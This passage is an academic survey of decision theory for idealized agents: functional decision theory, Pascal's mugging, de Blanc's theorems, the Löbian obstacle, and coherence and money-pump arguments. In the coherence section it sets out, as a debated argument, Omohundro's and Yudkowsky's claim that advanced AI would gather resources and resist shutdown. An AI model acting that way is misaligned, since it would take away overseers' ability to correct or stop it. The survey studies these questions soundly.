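The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a journal, published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He accepts that an agent can benefit from being disposed to refuse blackmail, since blackmailers will leave it alone. But he argues that an agent who is blackmailed anyway, and would lose far more by refusing than by paying, has no reason to refuse. In another example, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing.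 Under the theory, he should therefore have children. Schwarz finds this absurd, because the man already exists and having children will only make his life worse.

Defenders of functional decision theory reply that the comparison is unfair. A follower of causal decision theory does better in the man's position only because his father followed a different theory. If father and son always reason alike, followers of causal decision theory are mostly never born. This is a fair answer to the charge that followers of functional decision theory do worse than others, but it doesn't give the man, who exists, a reason to make himself miserable.

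William MacAskill sharpened the point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), a post on LessWrong. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but the agent can see that it contains a bomb, which will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it expected the agent to take the right-hand box. If it had expected the agent to take the left-hand box, it would have left that box empty. Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box. MacAskill argues that this violates a basic principle that an agent who knows exactly what each action will bring should take the one with the better result.

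The usual reply is that an agent who would go left will almost certainly never see a bomb. A policy of going left saves $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion, so it is worth following unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill can accept this arithmetic and still disagree, because the dispute is over whether to judge a choice by the policy it belongs to or by what the agent knows when it chooses. No mathematical result in this area, including the FairBot theorem, is relevant to that question.

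A second group of objections concerns whether functional decision theory is well defined. MacAskill imagines two calculators that are identical except that one shows a minus sign exactly where the other shows none. They compute different functions if the sign means the same on both, but the same function if it has the opposite meaning where the second one comes from. Nothing inside the machines determines which function each computes. The theory's advice depends on which other systems share an agent's decision function, and there may be no fact about that if there is no fact about which function a physical system computes. Defenders answer that every decision theory takes a model of the situation as its input, and that causal decision theory has no method for discovering causes either. But scientists can find causes by experiment, and they have no comparable way to find out which function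 a brain or a machine computes.

Even with the function fixed, the agent has to consider what would follow if a deterministic function returned something it does not return, which is like asking what would be true if 2 + 2 were 5. Such statements are called *logical counterfactuals*, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general account of them.

Löb's theorem undermines the obvious test for whether an outcome would follow from an action, which is whether one can prove that it follows. *Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, shows this with a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note. In a simple version, the agent first looks for a proof of the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing". If it finds a proof, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. If a proof exists, the agent takes the five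 and gets $5, so the first half of the sentence is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten and a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. The existence of a proof would thus make the sentence true, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

The same thing happened to DIMCID, and the same reasoning makes FairBot cooperate with itself. Forum writers found ways to block particular cases, such as having the agent take any action it can prove it won't take, which rules out such proofs as long as the system is consistent. None of these repairs has become a general theory. Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements (see the next section), doesn't supply one either. For now, functional decision theory gives definite advice only where people can already agree on what depends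 on the agent's decision, as they can with an exact copy of the agent.

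## Proofs of limits: unbounded utility and self-trust

Two other puzzles from the circle that produced the FairBot results ended in proofs of what idealized agents cannot do. An agent that gives every computable possibility some probability and puts no upper limit on value cannot rank its options by expected utility. Löb's theorem, which also makes two FairBots cooperate, prevents an agent that acts only on proofs from approving a successor that reasons as it does.

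### Pascal's mugging

In the puzzle Yudkowsky posted in October 2007, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

The stranger is almost certainly lying, but an expected utility calculation multiplies the small chance of truth by the stakes. An agent using Solomonoff induction gives a hypothesis a prior probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The magic powers take many bits to describe, but 3^^^^3 takes very few, because a short program can compute it. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill the Bible and then a 1, multiplying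 it by 3^^^^3 would still give, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3. A person would dismiss the stranger's claim, but Yudkowsky worried that a machine would have no common sense outside its code to overrule the calculation.

Pascal's wager promised infinite rewards, and the standard answer is that there are many possible gods, whose rewards and punishments cancel out. Readers gave the same answer to the mugging, suggesting that paying the stranger might be as likely to kill the people as to save them. Another commenter replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. With finite stakes this large, the cancellation has to be exact, because any remaining difference decides what the agent does. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) still defends a "many muggers" reply of this kind and argues that it requires no change to classical decision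 theory.

### De Blanc's theorem

A simple gamble, the St Petersburg game, shows how an expected utility can fail to exist. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ, the player gets 2ⁿ units of utility. The expected utility is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no finite total. If the payoffs alternate between gains and losses, the series is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … and has no total at all. Now cap the payoff at 1,024 units. The first ten terms still contribute 1 each, but all the later ones together contribute only 1, so the game is worth 11.

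A person can refuse to believe that anyone would run such a game, but Peter de Blanc showed that an agent with a Solomonoff-style prior cannot. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) models the environment as an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has seen the outputs for a few inputs and is considering a new input *k*. It gives some probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen. These probabilities may shrink further down the list of all programs, but each stays above a positive lower bound that a computer could calculate. The agent's utility is a computable, unbounded function of the output. The proof takes four steps.

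1. Let B(*n*) be the largest output that any of the first *n* programs gives on input *k*, ignoring programs that never finish. B grows so fast that it overtakes every computable function infinitely often.
2. Convert each program that finishes into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis matches everything the agent has seen, and on input *k* it returns something whose utility, positive or negative, is at least as large in size as the program's output.
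3. The conversion is mechanical, so the probabilities of these hypotheses also have a computable floor. They cannot shrink faster than some computable function allows.
4. By step 1, the utilities outrun that function infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore contribute at least 1, in size, to the sum, and a series with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

If utilities are bounded, the sum always converges. So under a prior of this kind, a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

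*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents like AIXI, which act repeatedly and compare whole policies. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The agent then has no grounds for choosing between paying and refusing, whereas Yudkowsky feared it would be bullied into paying. The many-muggers reply also fails for such an agent, because gains and losses can't cancel in a sum that has no value.

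De Blanc listed the assumptions one could drop. His agent cares only about its own perceptions, which he compared to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of the people themselves. An agent that cared about other things might avoid the result, depending on its utility function. Some uncomputable utility functions are unbounded and still have finite expectations. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses. He thought the simplest remedy was a bounded utility function.

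Robin Hanson had suggested changing the probabilities instead. Few people can decide the fate of 3^^^^3 others, so a hypothesis that gives someone this power should lose probability in proportion to the number affected. This "leverage penalty" removes the computable floor that de Blanc's proof requires. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might dismiss such a hypothesis even when the evidence made it worth taking seriously. Paul Christiano raised another difficulty in the discussion of *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022). If one decision could affect 3^^^3 people, it is also possible that 3^^^3 people in ordinary situations are making correlated decisions, which would make the stakes just as large without giving anyone unusual leverage.

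### What a bound on utility costs

A bound on utility guarantees that the expected-utility sum converges, but a very high bound doesn't stop Pascal's mugger. If an agent's utility levels off only after 3^^^^3 lives, his threat still outweighs everything else. To resist him, the agent needs a bound low enough that tiny probabilities stay unimportant. Philosophers have worked out what such a bound commits an agent to.

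*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) includes an example in which a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of one percent, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. One must either refuse some trade however much the prize grows, or accept near-certain death for a minute chance of a vast reward. Beckstead and Thomas call these options timidity and recklessness. The only other choice is to deny that "better than" is transitive. An agent that maximizes expected utility is timid if its utility function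 is bounded and reckless if it is unbounded.

Timidity has odd results even when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose that 10¹⁰ happy years bring someone very close to the maximum utility, and that a bounded agent must choose between two gambles for them on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The agent chooses the first, because the extra years add less utility than the extra second of misery takes away.

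A ceiling on the total value of the world also makes local choices depend on remote events. Helping hundreds of millions of very poor people would be almost worthless if enough good things had already happened in distant galaxies. A bounded agent still bets on some unlikely possibilities. For example, historians in a utopia might not quite be able to rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling and further help adds almost nothing. The agent may therefore choose a benefit that reaches only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, over one that reaches everyone alive.

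An agent could instead ignore outcomes below some probability threshold. But any outcome falls below the threshold if described in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by discounting only the extreme ends of a gamble's range of outcomes. Under the repaired rule, a gamble that creates 10⁸⁰ lives with probability just below the threshold is no better than one that creates a single life with probability just above it.

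Unbounded utility is no easier to accept. A reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward for certain. It also values a St Petersburg gamble above every prize the gamble could pay, so it would exchange any winnings for another play. Christiano showed that unbounded preferences cause trouble even without a utility function. His argument uses a series of prizes, each less attractive than a coin flip between the next prize and nothing. A gamble pays nothing with probability ½, the first prize with probability ¼, the second with probability ⅛, and so on. If every outcome, including the nothing, is replaced with a coin flip between nothing and the next prize up, every replacement is an improvement, but the new gamble has the same probabilities as the old one. The gamble is therefore better than itself. To avoid the contradiction, one has to give up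 unbounded preferences or deny that infinitely many improvements make a gamble better. Several commenters chose the second option, since real decisions might never involve infinite mixtures.

The charge that bounded agents care about distant galaxies also applies more widely. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) starts with a lottery W that creates 2, 4, 8, … happy lives with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, …, and adds a separate coin toss. On heads, lottery X creates one life and lottery Y creates twice W's number minus one. On tails, X and Y swap. Taken alone, each creates 1, 3, 7, … lives with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, …, so W is better than either. If distant events never affect which local option is better, then W here with a second copy of W in another galaxy must be better than X here with Y there. But however the coins land, X and Y together create twice W's number, the same as the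 two copies of W. So anyone who cares only about the number of happy lives, and prefers better prizes at the same odds, must sometimes let distant events affect which local option is better.

A bounded agent can avoid this by having separate ceilings for nearby and distant value. Then no distant improvement, however great, can make up for a large enough loss nearby. A single ceiling on total value allows such compensation but brings back the dependence on distant events. Russell doesn't choose between the theories, and calls all the consistent ones strange.

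Designers can still bound a machine's utility, whatever philosophers decide about value, but a bound may not guarantee a best plan for an agent that acts indefinitely. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalizes AIXI to utility functions other than a sum of rewards and finds that some of these functions have no optimal policy if they are not continuous. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 − 1/*t* for pressing a button at step *t* and 0 for never pressing it. Its utility never exceeds 1, but no plan is best, because pressing the button one step later is always better.

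### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

A machine that rewrites itself, or builds a better machine, needs some reason to trust the result. The LessWrong page *Tiling agents* defines a tiling agent as one that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem for agents that take an action only if they can prove it meets some standard, such as being safe.

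Let T be a proof system that includes arithmetic, and write Safe(*b*) for "action *b* is safe". As before, □ means "T has a proof that". Agent A₁ takes an action only if T proves it safe. A₁ is considering whether to build A₂, which is more capable but follows the same rule with the same T.

1. A₁ can't predict A₂'s actions in detail, or it would have no need of A₂. It therefore has to prove something general, that whatever A₂ does will be safe.
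2. A₁ can read A₂'s code and prove that if A₂ does *b*, then □Safe(*b*).
3. To conclude that *b* is safe, A₁ needs T to prove □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*) for every action that A₂ might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. A₁ would have to check all of them in advance, which is the work it wanted A₂ to do.

This is the *Löbian obstacle*. A₁ would accept any particular proof that A₂ showed it, but it cannot endorse all of A₂'s proofs in advance, even if A₂ is safe. By the same argument, A₁ cannot endorse all of its own proofs in advance.

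Adding the axiom "whatever this system proves is true" to T produces a system that, by Löb's theorem, proves everything, including that every action is safe. A₁ can instead use a stronger system than A₂'s, with an extra axiom that T is reliable. It may then approve A₂, but A₂'s own successor must use a still weaker system. Each generation can prove less than the one before, and the extra axioms eventually run out.

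### Attempts to get round it

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers letting the successor, A₂, think but not act. A₁ can then use A₂ as a theorem-proving assistant and deal with its conclusions one at a time. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean putting part of its source code off limits. This approach is workable, but it excludes the case that made the problem interesting, in which the successor acts on its own judgement.

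Limiting the length of A₂'s proofs also helps in principle. If A₂ uses only proofs of up to *n* symbols, A₁ can examine every string up to that length. Whether or not it finds a proof that a given action is safe, it can then establish that if such a short proof exists, the action is safe. But this crude check takes at least as much work as A₂'s own search. To find out what checks that take less work could achieve, we need to know how long the proofs must be. Levine lists a closely related question as open in 2026: given a *k*-symbol proof of the premise of Löb's theorem, how long is the shortest proof of its conclusion?

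Others have looked for a different logic. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, identifies four conditions that together produce Löb's theorem in a logic of knowledge or belief:

- The agent can consider sentences that refer to themselves.
- If it believes "A implies B" and believes A, it believes B.
- If it believes something, it believes that it believes it.
- It believes every theorem of the logic.

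The standard logic of knowledge, S5, meets all four conditions and also requires that whatever an agent knows is true. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every sentence, including false ones. The standard logic of belief, KD45, fails in a similar way, because an agent that takes its own beliefs to be consistent ends up believing a contradiction. Ahrenbach proposes two combined logics of knowledge and belief that avoid these results by relaxing the usual axioms. These logics are useful for modelling human-like reasoners, who don't always know what they believe, but less useful to A₁, because ordinary proof in arithmetic meets all four conditions.

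Probability offers a more promising way around the problem. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The second condition on Ahrenbach's list fails if "believes" means "considers at least 99% likely", because an agent may be 99% sure of A and 99% sure that A implies B, yet only 98% sure of B. Without that condition, the proof of Löb's theorem doesn't work. Armstrong's remark removed the objection, but it didn't prove that any probabilistic agent would trust its successor.

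Such an agent needs sensible probabilities for unproved statements about what programs will do. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a way to assign these probabilities. As Levine describes it, a logical inductor sets a price ℙₙ(*φ*) for each arithmetical sentence *φ* on each day *n*, as if the sentence were a stock, while a slow process of deduction reveals more and more theorems. A share in effect pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The prices must be such that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy and bounded possible losses can make unlimited profits.

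If a fast program could list infinitely many provable sentences whose prices never rose above 90 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect a dollar and repeat, gaining at least ten cents each time without limit. The criterion rules this out, so prices on such a list have to approach a dollar, often long before the proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved a form of self-trust. Given only that its own later price for a sentence will be above 70 cents, a logical inductor now prices the sentence at roughly 70 cents or more. This is close to the self-trust that A₁ could not achieve with proofs, since the inductor defers to reasoning it hasn't yet done.

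It is still some way from a solution. The criterion limits a trader's total profit but not the error on any given day, so the prices can be badly wrong for a very long time before they improve. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. The self-trust covers only beliefs, so an agent could trust all of its successor's probabilities and still have no assurance about what the successor would do with them.

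In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust in terms of decisions. An agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it does not prefer to modify that later self. Their first theorem concerns the version of updateless decision theory in which an agent chooses its whole policy at once. If results depend only on outward behaviour, any policy that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The proof is short because the agent has already settled every future action, which avoids the difficulty of trusting a judgement it cannot predict.

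Their second theorem is about agents that choose one action at a time, which is more realistic. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. Green twice pays $10, red twice pays $5 and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, and it would have reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption and then prove that the agent doesn't prefer to modify itself. This dissatisfies them because the agent's trust in itself comes from the assumption that its decisions are good, not from how it makes them. They try to replace the assumption with more detailed ones. They present all the results as mathematical sketches.

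### Systems that do not act on proofs

Bill Hibbard noted in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that AI's recent successes had come from a shift from logic towards statistical learning. A trained neural network doesn't search for a proof before it acts, so the derivation above doesn't apply to it. The obstacle is therefore no reason to expect that such a system would refuse to help build its successor, or that its goals would change if it helped.

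The obstacle would matter to engineers who wanted a self-improving system to prove every new version safe. Even then, they could keep the proof checker fixed and rely on their own reasons for trusting it, much as in Weaver's restriction on rewriting source code. A commenter on Demski's project proposal, *Seeking collaborators*, similarly suggested that researchers could allow a fixed upper level in the learning algorithm while the AI beneath it became very powerful. To the commenter, the obstacle seemed important mainly for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence.

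The wider question of trust doesn't depend on proofs. Demski and colleagues see the same structure when a person decides whether to rely on an AI's judgement, or when an AI has to let people change it. In both cases, the one who trusts can't predict everything the other will do. Nobody has a theorem showing when that trust is justified for learned systems, and Demski and colleagues say that tiling theorems have a long way to go before offering much practical advice.

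## Must an agent that cannot be exploited maximize expected utility?

De Blanc's agent maximizes expected utility because he defined it that way. Nobody builds neural networks to that specification, but Omohundro and Yudkowsky argued that any sufficiently capable machine would come to behave like an expected-utility maximizer, whatever its original design. If they were right, results about idealized maximizers apply to real AI, as several of the other forum arguments assume.

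### From waste to utility

Economists had derived expected utility from axioms, but a machine with a complicated history might not satisfy any given set of axioms. Omohundro acknowledged this in his 2007 talk (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*) and proposed to start from waste instead. Anything a system does takes space, time, matter and free energy, meaning energy that can do useful work. He used the term "vulnerability" for a disposition that uses these resources without any benefit by the system's own standards. A machine has an obvious reason to remove its vulnerabilities, and he claimed that a machine without any must behave as a rational economic agent.

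He expected self-improving machines to be more thorough than animals about removing their weaknesses. A bird once attacked its own reflection in the bumper of his family's car for hours, and came back every day for a month. Evolution would remove that weakness only if shiny bumpers were common enough for the birds that ignored them to leave more offspring. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for weaknesses that would show up in situations it has never met.

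Yudkowsky's tutorial, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, makes the same argument with dominated strategies in place of wasted resources. Together the two versions amount to this:

1. If an agent's choices cannot be described as maximizing expected utility, there is some situation in which it will follow a dominated strategy.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
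3. So the choices of a sufficiently advanced AI can be described as maximizing expected utility.
4. An agent that fits this description pursues goals in the world, and therefore tends to gather resources and resist shutdown.
5. So a sufficiently advanced AI will tend to do those things.

The first three steps follow the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reconstruction in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which he published as EJT. He denies step 1. Other critics deny that capable machines would remove every weakness, or that maximizing expected utility has the consequences in step 4.

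### The axioms and the theorems

Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y, and X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X. The mixture *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. In this notation, the four axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem are:

- *Completeness*: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
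- *Independence*: if X ≻ Y, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for any Z and any *p* strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function has a higher expected value for whichever of two lotteries the agent prefers. Getting from the theorem to step 1 requires showing that violating any axiom leads to a dominated strategy.

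The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given, as they are at a roulette wheel. Savage's theorem also covers cases like horse races, where people disagree about the odds. It uses a different set of axioms about preferences to derive both a utility function and the agent's own probabilities. Both theorems take completeness as an axiom, and neither involves losses.

Dutch book arguments concern sets of bets that lose the agent money however things turn out. Suppose someone thinks a coin is 60% likely to land heads and 70% likely to land tails. To that person, a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails is worth 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they will swap a whole apple for it and end up with 0.8 apples either way. Yudkowsky's tutorial also has a subtler case. A bookmaker buys and sells tickets that pay $1 each if they win. His prices are 60 cents for "it rains",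 20 cents for "it rains and the match is off", and 70 cents for "the match is off, given rain", which is refunded if it stays dry. The first and last prices imply that the 20-cent ticket should cost 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents. A customer who sells him ten 60-cent tickets and ten 70-cent tickets, and buys ten 20-cent tickets, gains $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the match goes ahead.

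An agent can be exploited by bets like these if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability. But the arguments constrain only beliefs, so an agent whose probabilities follow those rules can still have circular preferences.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to what step 1 needs. It shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. Suppose an agent must choose a policy before it knows the weather. One policy is worth 4 in rain and 0 in sunshine, another is worth 0 in rain and 4 in sunshine, and a cautious one is worth 1 in both. Tossing a coin between the first two is worth 2 on average in either kind of weather, so the cautious policy is dominated. The cautious policy also never maximizes expected utility, because whatever the probability of rain,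 one of the first two has an expected utility of at least 2.

Yudkowsky called the complete class theorem the real argument, though he said he could not reduce it to a simple demonstration. In a footnote, he described his examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. But the weather example works only because every result has already been assigned a number. As Thornley points out, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it cannot show that they must be.

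### Money pumps in cents

The remaining way to support step 1 is to construct a money pump for each axiom. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Yudkowsky's simplest example involves pizza. A customer prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, which violates Transitivity. The waiter is about to hand him a mushroom slice.

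1. He pays one cent to have pineapple instead.
2. The waiter offers to change the pineapple to onion for free, and he accepts.
3. The waiter offers to change the onion to mushroom for free, and he accepts.

He now has the slice he started with and one cent less. Refusing every offer would have been better.

The customer loses because he thinks about one swap at a time. If he had known all the offers, he would have seen that accepting the onion slice leads back to mushroom, which he likes less than pineapple. He would have stopped at pineapple, having paid a cent for something he wanted. Philosophers therefore set a higher standard: the agent must lose even when it knows in advance every trade it will be offered. In his 2022 book on money pumps, Johan Gustafsson tries to support all four axioms with arguments that meet this standard.

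The tutorial's money pump for Independence takes two cents from an agent that violates the axiom. In a well-known experiment, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), which is equivalent to 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), so no utility function fits both preferences.

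Someone who must win a coin toss before getting either of the other two options faces the 45% and 50% gambles. Suppose a switch determines which option she gets if she wins, and it starts at "$1 million for certain". Before the toss she prefers the gamble on the larger prize, so she pays a cent to move the switch. She wins the toss, now prefers the certain million, and pays another cent to move it back. Here too, she can look ahead and, if she expects to move the switch back, save both cents by leaving it alone. She can also pay once and stick to her plan after winning the toss.

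### Preferential gaps

Thornley questions the completeness axiom, which many people would assume without argument because an agent offered two things has to do something. He argues that an agent can lack a preference in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar, in which case they have a preferential gap.

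The agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them. A utility function would have to give the album the same number as each of the other two prizes, which is impossible because the egg with a dollar must get a higher number than the egg alone. So no utility function over these prizes represents the agent. According to Thornley, Omohundro missed this case because he assumed that preferences without cycles must form a complete ranking.

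Incomplete preferences still have plenty of structure. In *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), Nau dropped Completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty. The remaining axioms give a set of expected-utility measures instead of a single one. The agent prefers one option to another when the first has higher expected utility under every measure in the set.

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose the agent holds the egg and the dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it may agree to swap them for the album. It may then agree to swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves it with the egg it started with and a dollar less.

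But the agent's preferences don't require it to accept either offer. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, the agent will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. It doesn't prefer anything still on offer to the album, so it loses nothing by following the policy.

Thornley shows that the policy never forces an agent to choose against its preferences in a longer series of trades, if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what is coming. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B, which is worse than A, and C. The policy excludes B, and this goes against the agent's preferences only if B is better than C. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken A when it could.

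John Wentworth had earlier proposed that an agent with gaps should trade only for something it strictly prefers. This rule also stops Chang's pump, but it can make the agent miss out on gains. Suppose the agent has only the egg, can swap it for the album, and could then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. Under Wentworth's rule, it refuses the first swap and never gets the dollar.

### Gustafsson's answer

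Thornley's policy makes a choice depend on an option that is no longer available, but Gustafsson holds that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. On his view, swapping the album (B) for the bare egg (A−) is not irrational, since the agent has no preference between them. Yet swapping A for B and then B for A− is irrational as a sequence, and Gustafsson also holds that every irrational sequence contains an irrational choice, so the irrational choice must have been giving up A. He concludes that an agent should always take A over a later choice between A− and B, and he uses this requirement to build a money pump in which an agent with incomplete preferences must lose.

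Thornley replies that Gustafsson is describing what rationality requires, while a forecast about AI must be about what machines will do. The forecast depends on advanced machines disregarding the offers they have declined. But a machine could easily keep a record of those offers, and it would have a good reason to consult the record, since this protects it from the money pump. Thornley's reply succeeds as an objection to the forecast, whatever the right theory of rationality is.

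Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume Completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. His argument for Continuity also involves no guaranteed loss. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B than any gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. It will pay a cent to remove a risk of C, whether that risk is 10%, 1% or one in a billion. This may be extravagant, but the agent gets some protection against C each time it pays.

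Some readers objected that Thornley's conclusion depended on how he defined "coherence theorem". One commenter on his post used the term loosely, for any proof that an agent following certain principles must have a certain property, which plainly includes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The commenter compared Thornley's title to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem might not hold. Thornley accepted that the term could be used that way, but replied that step 1 would still be unproved. The commenter also doubted that anyone believed such a strong claim, but Omohundro presented it as a theorem in 2007, and Yudkowsky wrote that failing to fit expected utility "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies".

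### Would the gaps close by themselves?

Wentworth returned to the subject with David Lorell in 2023. They modeled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto, and argued that the subagents would do better by making a deal.

Suppose a committee of two subagents will receive one of two offers, each with probability ½. The first offer would give the first subagent 10 units and take 1 unit from the second. The other would do the reverse. If each subagent vetoes any offer that hurts it, the committee refuses both and gains nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 units. The agreement sets a rate for trading one subagent's interests against the other's, which the committee's incomplete preferences lacked.

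*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives the most thorough formal answer. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans and keeps those that are acceptable at the time of choice. It may then follow any of these that no other acceptable plan dominated at an earlier time. He proves that this rule makes an agent with incomplete preferences invulnerable, which is a direct counterexample to step 1. The preferences needn't be transitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference. The proof also covers chance events, including cases in which the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do after it.

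Petersen then considers whether the agent would gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. He argues informally that it would not if it knows what choices lie ahead. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may walk towards the hay, and an observer can then predict where it will end up, but the mule still doesn't prefer hay. When options turn up that the agent had never considered, some of the gaps in its preferences can close. Petersen proves a limit on this for cases without chance events, assuming that preference and comparability are both transitive. If the options fall into *n* groups that cannot be compared with each other, there are always at least *n* options among which the agent chooses arbitrarily.

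Wentworth objected in the comments that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete, so the gaps in its preferences close immediately. The committee example supports his objection. Refusing both offers is worse for both subagents than accepting both, so Petersen's rule excludes it. Three plans remain: accept both offers, accept only the first, or accept only the second. Each is the best plan under some weighting of the subagents' interests. For instance, accepting only the first is best if the first subagent's interests count more than ten times as much as the second's.

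Petersen replied that the agent has no preference for the plan it picked, and might pick another if offered the same choice again. Both descriptions are correct, since an agent's preferences within one plan can look complete from outside even though it was free to follow a different plan. Which description matters depends on what it is used for. The dispute mattered to them because Thornley had proposed gaps in preferences as a way to build machines that don't resist shutdown.

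*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) considers what an agent with incomplete preferences should do under uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. Francis and Gustafsson argue that the agent must prefer the left-hand box, because it offers the same chances of the egg and the album plus a dollar. This holds even though the agent has no preference between the two boxes' contents, however the coin landed. A set of utility functions like Nau's leads to the same choice, since the left-hand box has the higher expected value on each of them. So a capable agent does not have to satisfy Completeness, but if its preferences have gaps, it still has to satisfy many other constraints.

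*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the way developers collect alignment data, which is to ask people which of two answers is better without letting them reply that the answers are incomparable. It also models an AI that assists a person with several competing aims, and finds that the paper's results for a person with a single aim carry over only if one gives up Completeness. This is a reason to represent human preferences as incomplete, but not evidence about what the resulting AI will prefer.

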